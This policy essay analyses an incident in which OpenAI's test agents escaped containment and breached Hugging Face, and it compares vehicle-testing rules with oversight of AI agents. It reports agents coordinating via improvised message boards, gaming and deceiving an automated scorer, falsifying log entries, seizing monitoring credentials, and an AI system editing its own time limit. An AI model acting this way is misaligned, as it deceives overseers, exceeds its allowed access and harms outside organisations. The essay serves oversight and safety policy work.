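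OpenAI's report lists no alert between July 5 and July 19, so the company apparently had no warning while its agents were attacking Hugging Face, though it had received warnings earlier. Hugging Face's tools also detected signs of the attack. According to noze's summary, the tools didn't rate the alerts as serious enough, and nobody connected the signs while the attack was under way. Hugging Face says that connecting such signals eventually revealed the break-in.

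OpenAI probably had no rule that forced a test to stop. It doesn't say this outright, and it already had a response plan for AI safety incidents. But in its report it describes the on-call staff as giving advice, and it is only now defining which behaviour requires escalation and who may pause a test. A rule such as "stop if agents leave their assigned targets" would have ended the evaluation on June 27 even if staff had thought the activity harmless.

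The record also supports the claim that there was no quick way to tell whose agents they were, although this mostly affected what happened after the attack. On July 16, Hugging Face still didn't know which model had powered the agents. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation five days later. Knowing the owner on July 16 could not have protected Hugging Face, which had already cut off the agents. But it could have let OpenAI stop its tests three days earlier, before agents got into more of OpenAI's systems on July 19.

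Identifying the agents seems to have been easier inside OpenAI, since staff linked the June 27 activity to the right evaluation. The difficulty was connecting an outside victim's evidence with a test inside another company. Hugging Face would have needed to know whom to ask, and OpenAI would have needed to suspect its own agents when it read about the attack. Instead, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face to ask about OpenAI's own data.

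OpenAI wasn't the only developer whose tests affected outsiders some time before the public heard about it. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some of which dated back to April, at least three months earlier. METR also notes that agents from other companies have used improvised message boards, and cites a UK AI Security Institute incident report on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber tests.

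### What outside investigators could check

METR's investigation provides strong evidence of what the agents did but little evidence of how people responded. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the models' written reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13, which excluded both the sightings in May and the alert on July 19. The agreed questions also did not cover how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI investigated the incident. Almost all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. The account of why OpenAI missed the early warnings, including the decision on June 27, therefore relies on the company's own report.

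OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, but used free access to OpenAI's models that it values at roughly $400,000. The investigators acknowledge considering whether a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. This influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

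There was so much material that the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of it. They found several errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them.

A reader of the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the online forum LessWrong called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the kind of access the NTSB gets. The comparison is useful because the NTSB's report on the Tempe crash examined Uber's staffing and supervision as well as the car. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

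OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks, and Hugging Face reached the same conclusion. METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they had already found a way to produce the answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

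METR's explanation seems more convincing because it draws on the agents' messages and reasoning and accounts for why they kept going after they had the answers. The difference matters for monitoring because software that only looked for copied solutions could miss agents that were gathering information about the scorer or trying to change records the scorer might read.

The reports also differ on whether agents altered those records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The falsifications were small, obvious tests of the technique. METR found no sign of more extensive tampering but could not rule it out.

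According to both reports, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human reviewers, and described their plans openly in their reasoning. A monitor that relies only on the recorded commands could still be wrong about what happened. METR's finding also slightly strengthens the case that the breach met the deception part of California's definition of a critical safety incident.

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR didn't explain why, but thinks something outside the agents probably ended their runs. OpenAI's report doesn't mention this. A technical limit may be the most likely cause, but if a staff member ended those runs on purpose, someone at OpenAI may have known more that weekend than the published record suggests.

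### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI's August report describes several changes, some of them still in progress:

- *Monitoring:* Software will read the models' reasoning and actions during training and evaluation. The goal is to cover every run in which a model can use tools. OpenAI had previously concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents.
- *Alerts:* The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the software finds something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour.
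- *Stopping:* If the paged teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.
- *Authority:* A new protocol will define which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who can decide to pause or end a test.
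- *Central controls:* Staff will be able to stop all evaluations of a particular type, or all agents of a particular kind, across the company.

OpenAI has also restricted network access from its research systems and is isolating risky tests more strictly.

The stopping rule addresses the main failure on June 27, when staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to end it. Under the new rule, they would have had to stop it unless they could show that the alert was false. They probably could not have shown this, since the agents were scanning the network and passing messages. The rule is sensible for tests, because pausing one usually wastes only time and computing power.

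The central controls should also help. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models, but it found and shut down another version on July 29, ten days after the alert.

The two 30-minute periods could still add up to an hour between detection and a pause. At the average pace of July 11, Hugging Face would have recorded about 320 more actions in that time. The arrangement can therefore work only if alerts are triggered by early signs, such as a message board, and not just by an attack on another company.

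Impossible tasks could also serve as an early sign. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work longer. The company could remove impossible tasks, set shorter limits for them, or monitor agents more closely once they have been stuck for a long time.

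### Would the existing safeguards have worked?

OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour. It says its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on the riskiest ExploitGym tasks as unsafe. But ExploitGym tasks involve hacking software, so the classifiers would probably also have flagged agents that were doing the test properly, and staff would have needed another way to tell which alerts mattered.

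A second safeguard is a model that reviews certain actions before they run. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is better evidence because it concerns the attack itself. But OpenAI ran the experiments after learning what the agents had done, and it doesn't report how often the reviewer flagged harmless actions. As in the earlier example of 100,000 actions, a reviewer with a high detection rate could still raise far too many false alarms.

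OpenAI also tested models with the instructions and software from its coding product. The models tried to compromise systems outside their task less than 1% as often as they did with the simpler setup OpenAI uses for research models. This result concerns prevention, so it is weak evidence of whether a monitor would have noticed the behaviour. It does suggest that switching off safeguards for a test can make the test much more dangerous, as well as revealing more of what the model can do.

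OpenAI also says its new system for monitoring reasoning would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running at the time. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. METR found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. But METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't include checking how well safeguards worked, and OpenAI developed the monitoring system with the incident in mind.

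Even if the claim is right, more warning would not necessarily have prevented the attack. The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the breach, and the one on July 5 came six days before it. An extra day's notice would have helped only if staff had responded differently, so the rule about pausing is probably more important than the new monitor.

OpenAI plans to regularly test whether its technical controls work. Its report doesn't mention unannounced drills for the on-call staff, such as a harmless version of the June 27 alert.

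## Which vehicle rules suit the testing of AI agents

OpenAI decided for itself to restart its hacking tests on July 7, 2026, but a driverless-car company has less freedom because regulators can restrict where its cars operate. In November 2026, California's DMV ordered Waymo to take its cars off the state's freeways immediately after a series of traffic violations. A video from that month shows one of the cars trying to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then took its cars off highways in its other markets and has not said when they will return.

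In the same month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its tests. Lansing (2026) compares the two cases in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* and argues that companies with physical products are easier to regulate because they already answer to a regulator. The DMV could restrict Waymo at once because Waymo needs its permission to drive. OpenAI didn't need permission to run its tests, so Bonta has to persuade a court that they broke consumer-protection law and created a public nuisance. He wants the court to order OpenAI to test its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

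*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta alleges the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable", which OpenAI can still contest. But the two cases raise the question of which vehicle rules would work for agent tests.

### How an agent test differs from a drive

Vehicle rules rely on some features of roads that agent tests only partly share.

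| Feature | Vehicle test | Agent test |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A hazard develops over seconds | One action may take under a second, but an escape can take weeks |
| Number of copies | Usually one driver per car | Tens of thousands of agents at once, which may share what they learn |
| Bounded setting | Approved roads, speeds and weather | Network restrictions that an agent may get around |
| Visible harm | Bystanders and police can see a crash | Often visible only in logs, and the victim may not know who caused it |
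| Safe stop | Can block traffic or leave a car in danger | Usually safe while the agents are still contained |

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face faster than a person could follow, but the events leading up to the attack took 60 days. An agent left the first note for other agents on May 12, agents first reached the internet on May 26, and they broke into Hugging Face on July 11. A rule that works too slowly to stop an attack under way could still have prevented this one during those 60 days.

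Stopping an agent early is also safer. A developer that pauses agents while they solve puzzles in a closed environment loses some time and computing power. By the evening of July 11, according to OpenAI, agents had installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds. Stopping the agents then would not have removed the script.

Harm on the road is easier to see than harm from AI agents, but enforcement can still be weak. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* reports that many places still have no clear way to penalise a driverless car for a moving violation. Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, which cost it $65,065, or about $110 each. Applying vehicle law to AI agents would therefore carry over some of its weaknesses.

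### Permission in stages

On August 13, 2026, the truck developer Kodiak received a California permit to test with a safety driver. It must still complete driverless testing before it can deploy its trucks without a driver, according to The Trucker's *Kodiak receives permit for autonomous truck testing in California*. Staged permission works on roads because each stage resembles the next. The roads and software are similar, and the main change is that nobody is in the driver's seat.

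Agent tests could also run in stages. A developer might start with a few agents on a closed network, then add more, and only then allow limited internet access. B. Ravindran and Jayat Joshi argue in The New Indian Express that a model should earn wider access after someone has measured its behaviour at its current level of autonomy. They point out that training runs currently have no licence, inspectors or outside instruments.

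A target like California's 50,000 miles would be hard to translate to AI agents, because the risk depends on how many run together. If a developer runs 3,000 agents one at a time and none escapes, it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 would escape. If it then launches 20,000 agents together, that rate still allows up to about 20 escapes. A single escape may lead to more, because an agent that finds a way out can tell the others. In July, over 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message, according to METR. Each stage should therefore specify how many agents can run together.

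The model can also change during a stage. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply during one of the training runs behind its research model. A permit based on a check at the start of training would soon be out of date. The first message board also appeared in a training run, so a permit that covered only evaluations would not have applied to it.

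Finally, unlike cars, AI agents may try to work out how they are being scored. An agent that behaves well because it expects a check may behave differently without one. Staged permission therefore suits agents only if it includes repeated checks during training, limits on the number of agents, and some tests that the agents are unlikely to recognise as tests.

### A named supervisor

A test driver can supervise a car because there is only one to watch and most dangers are easy to recognise. Nobody could watch tens of thousands of agents this way, but a developer could still name one qualified person who is responsible for a model's tests, knows what the agents should be doing, and receives every report of unexpected behaviour.

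A supervisor might have helped OpenAI connect its early warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says the company "knew" in late May that its models were reaching the internet, though more precisely one team knew. That team noticed this before the hacking tests that set off the later alerts, so the supervisor would have to be responsible for the model and not just for a single test.

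Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, sufficient observation, meaningful control and timely intervention. Naming a supervisor on a form meets none of these conditions, so the rule should also specify what the supervisor can see and do. Streetsblog USA's *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) argues that remote helpers for robotaxis need defined powers, a log of their actions and a way to withdraw their authority quickly. The same requirements would suit supervisors of AI agents, particularly those who can give agents more access.

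### Immediate takeover

A test driver's duty to take over the car doesn't suit agent tests. A driver can keep driving the car, but no person could take over the work of 1,200 agents, and there is little reason to try. It would be more useful to let the person monitoring the agents stop the whole test immediately, without asking a manager.

Stopping agents also has to include shutting down whatever they have created. On July 20, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had made, disabled 311 software repositories they were using for messages, and shut down six groups of programs they had started. A stop button that ended only the agents' own sessions would have left all of this in place.

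### Disclosed latency

California requires companies to report the delay between a vehicle and its remote assistant. In an AI agent test, the important delay is the time from the first sign of trouble until the agent has completely stopped. Network delay hardly matters because the person supervising the test isn't steering.

At OpenAI, about 40 days passed between the sighting in late May and the first repairs on July 5. A company that reported only how fast its security staff answer a page would leave out that delay. This duty should therefore change to cover the whole response, including the time a report spends with a team that doesn't recognise its importance. Developers should disclose the longest delay as well as the average, as California requires for vehicles.

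### An automatic safe state

In Germany, an autonomous vehicle must stop safely if it loses its radio link or someone gains unauthorised access to that link. The rule works because the vehicle can often detect the problem itself. Its main drawback is that a stopped car can be dangerous. Popular Science reports that as many as five Waymo cars blocked police and emergency crews on their way to a shooting in Austin.

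This duty also suits agent tests, and could be stricter for agents than for vehicles because a contained test can usually stop without hurting anyone. An agent test should stop automatically if its agents scan a network outside their assigned targets, contact each other without permission, or take control of a service that contains or monitors them. Some of these stops would be false alarms, but the developer could restart the test after checking.

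Agents must not be able to alter the mechanism that stops them. Passi and Singh describe how Sakana AI's research system, The AI Scientist, sometimes exceeded the time limit for an experiment and tried to change the code to extend the limit, when it should have shortened the experiment. A time limit is a weak safeguard if the agent can edit the file that contains it.

### An emergency contact

A telephone line that answers within 30 seconds helps a police officer beside a robotaxi, who can see which company to call. Such a line at OpenAI would have been little use to Hugging Face at first, because Hugging Face could not tell who was attacking it.

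California's two-minute limit for telling a fleet to avoid an emergency area is a better model. Under a similar rule for AI agents, the victim of an agent attack could send the addresses and stolen credentials used in it to every large developer through a shared channel. Developers would then have a fixed time, perhaps an hour, to search their own tests for a match.

If Hugging Face already had the name of OpenAI's server when it announced the attack on July 16, such a channel might have helped OpenAI trace the attack to its own agents four days earlier. Identifying the particular agents would have been harder, because agents from several evaluation runs reached the internet through the same software service. Recording each run's connections separately would partly serve the purpose of a number plate, by showing which run a connection came from.

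### A safety case

In its safety case, a car company describes where the vehicle will drive and argues that it can do so safely, and the DMV can reject the argument. The boundary of an agent test is harder to describe because it depends on what every connected service can reach.

That is also a good reason to require a safety case. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but the service they downloaded software from did. A reviewer who asked what each service could connect to would have found this route without knowing about the flaw that let the agents use it. The reviewer might also have asked why agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other all used the same service.

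The duty suits AI agents if someone outside the company can reject a weak case. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe a different approach in California's SB 53, where companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. They see this as a way to learn about the risks before writing stricter rules. But a company can still start a test before anyone has checked its case. The advocacy group ARI (2026) would go further and hold developers' published safety frameworks to federal minimum standards.

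### Proof of ability to pay

California's requirement that vehicle companies be able to pay $5 million in damages makes sense for cars because a single car can injure only a limited number of people, and the victims usually know which car hit them. But an AI agent can harm many companies at once, and some may never discover what caused the harm.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing resources to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. His request is 20 times California's $5 million figure, but it isn't an estimate of the damage. Ravindran and Joshi say Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure.

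OpenAI could easily show that it has $5 million, so the duty would need a higher amount and would mainly affect small developers. Germany makes a vehicle's keeper pay regardless of fault. An equivalent rule for agents would be more useful to the victims of a large developer, because they would not have to prove what went wrong inside another company's test.

### What would have changed on June 27

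On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue after tracing a network scan to it. The table shows how each duty, with the changes described above, would apply to that decision.

| Duty | Does it suit agent tests? | Effect on June 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Staged permission | With changes | A stop, if the permit limited agents to their assigned targets |
| Named supervisor | With changes | A better-informed decision, perhaps, but no forced stop |
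| Immediate takeover | No; replace it with a power to stop | None, because staff chose not to stop the test |
| Disclosed latency | With changes | None |
| Automatic safe state | Yes | A stop, if scanning outside the targets triggered it |
| Emergency contact | With changes | None, because Hugging Face was not yet under attack |
| Safety case | Yes, if an outsider can reject it | A stop, if the test had to end once a key claim proved false |
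| Ability to pay | With changes | None |

Every duty that would have forced a stop takes the decision away from the staff on call. Only the automatic safe state does this inherently, so a permit or safety case would need an added clause that ends the test when agents break its conditions.

Even a forced stop might have achieved little, since agents had a new message board by the day after the tests resumed in July. The conditions for restarting were therefore at least as important as the stop. Staged permission could have required OpenAI to run a few agents first, including some with tasks they couldn't solve, and to show that the agents stayed within bounds. A trial of a few days might have exposed the problem, given how quickly the new board appeared, although a trial with so few agents could have missed it.

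### Proposals to copy vehicle rules

OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, once compared AI safety with road safety. They wrote that better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made cars safer without stopping people from driving. They used the comparison to argue for wide access to AI, not for test permits.

Other proposals borrow particular parts of vehicle or aviation law:

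- *The AI Driver's Licence*, a proposal on the online forum LessWrong, would require users of advanced AI to hold a licence. Its purpose is to reduce misuse, so it concentrates on how people use AI after its development. It also quotes Altman's 2023 call for an agency that would license any effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away.
- The think tank interface proposes levels of autonomy for AI agents, based partly on the law on autonomous vehicles. The levels would help courts and insurers decide who is responsible, as vehicle law shifts responsibility from the driver to the manufacturer when the driver loses effective control.
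- Anthropic has proposed a testing regime in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

Altman's 2023 idea is the closest to a testing permit because it would apply to the developer's work as well as the finished product. But none of these proposals combines a permit for each stage of testing with a qualified person responsible for supervision, as California does for cars. A licence for users would not have affected OpenAI's July tests unless it also covered a developer's own staff. The levels of autonomy would have helped mainly after the attack, in deciding who should pay.

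Such schemes also need institutions that don't yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology criticises OpenAI's proposal for federal rules because it leaves measurement methods, thresholds and assessors largely unspecified. The DMV can count miles and check a driver's record, but a regulator of agent tests would first have to decide what to measure.

The UK is considering compulsory testing before AI companies release their models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* notes that such a rule would have to specify whether it covers only the model or also an agent with tools, credentials and network access. This matters because a model that is harmless without a network connection may be dangerous with one. Testing before release would also come too late to prevent a model from escaping during training.

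### Recorded authorisation before consequential actions

One approach is to make an agent wait for a person's recorded approval before it does anything consequential, such as contacting an outside computer. The agent's speed then doesn't matter, and an investigator can see who allowed each action. Agents in a closed test should rarely need such approval, so the reviewer would have time to consider each request.

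Some of OpenAI's agents might have respected such a step. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, but a person in that position could have refused.

However, reviewers can stop only the actions that are sent to them for approval. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by misusing a service they had permission to use for downloading software, so a reviewer might never have received a request. People also approve many dangerous requests that they do see, as Anthropic's experiment with planted commands showed. Fewer requests might make reviewers more careful, but the testers in that experiment let most dangerous commands through even early in a session.

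### Automated monitors with people on call

OpenAI relies mainly on software that reads what its agents do and alerts staff when something looks wrong. It argues that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". Software is the only practical way to check tens of thousands of agents continuously. OpenAI's agents also often wrote openly about their plans, which made them easier to monitor.

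The June 27 alert is the best argument against relying on this arrangement, because the monitor worked and people still let the test continue. OpenAI's new rule on pausing tests would address much of this problem if staff follow it even when a pause would delay important work.

Detection is also less certain than OpenAI's account suggests. The company used what it learned from the attack to make its monitor better at finding the same kinds of behaviour in past runs. Good results on those runs are weak evidence that the monitor would detect a new method. Agents might also learn to hide their plans or take control of the monitor. By July 19, the agents had obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

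### Limits on what agents can reach

If people supervise agents poorly, it may be better to limit the damage agents can do when nobody notices a problem. Passi and Singh support part of this argument, saying that users can become "liability sponges", who take the blame for failures they couldn't prevent. They recommend practical controls that restrict an agent before it starts, but they still consider human oversight necessary because agents will always fail sometimes.

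Limits don't depend on anyone's attention, and they can be less of a burden than developers expect. After the attack, OpenAI first blocked its research agents' access to the service they had misused, then removed that service from their environment. A developer could give many agents a fixed copy of the software they need, with no live connection to anything else.

OpenAI thought it already had limits, but its agents found an unknown flaw, then found others after staff fixed the first. A more capable model may be better at finding flaws than the people who built the environment. Without monitoring, the developer might not learn that a limit had failed. Strict limits also make some tests less useful, since testing in a sealed environment doesn't reveal how an agent behaves on the open internet.

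### Outside evaluators with authority inside the company

Employees may hesitate to stop a test that their colleagues need for a product launch. An outside evaluator has less reason to let the test continue. Asma Shora argues in Hindustan Times for independent audits with continuous access that the company cannot withdraw. She compares this with the constant scrutiny of banks.

She also sets out the main objections, which are that an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has a conflict of interest and can see only what the company allows. METR's investigation of the July attack illustrates both. METR put over 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. OpenAI did provide more data when the investigators pointed out gaps, although it was free to refuse.

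Legal powers could solve part of this problem. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* suggests that the law should require companies to admit investigators once an incident reaches a set level of severity, but such an investigation would begin after the harm. To stop a test on June 27, an evaluator with the authority to do so would have needed to hear about the alert, understand it and judge it differently from OpenAI's staff. It isn't clear that an outsider, who would know less about the company's systems, would have done so.

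### Trials that could settle the disagreement

Supporters of these approaches disagree partly about facts that a developer could test. The trials below would use harmless copies of real systems.

| Approach | The fact it depends on | A trial that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded authorisation | Dangerous actions reach a reviewer, who refuses them | Plant rare dangerous requests, and have specialists look for actions that bypass approval |
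| Automated monitors | Monitors detect new methods, and staff stop the test in time | Fix the monitor's design, then have outsiders invent escapes it has never seen |
| Limits on access | Agents can't get past the limits, and the test remains useful | Reward agents for escaping a sealed copy, and compare their scores on solvable tasks with and without the limits |
| Outside evaluators | Outsiders correctly stop tests that employees would continue | Give both groups the same alerts, some dangerous and some harmless, and compare their decisions |

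The trial of outside evaluators could be fairly small. Suppose employees stop 50% of the dangerous tests and outsiders stop 80%. If each group judged about 40 separate dangerous alerts, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need harmless alerts, because an evaluator who stopped every test would get a perfect score on the dangerous ones.

The alerts should resemble the one on June 27, when the staff had a plausible innocent explanation for what they saw. Stopping a test should also inconvenience the participants, for example by delaying their own work. Otherwise they might stop tests in the trial that they would let run on an ordinary weekend.
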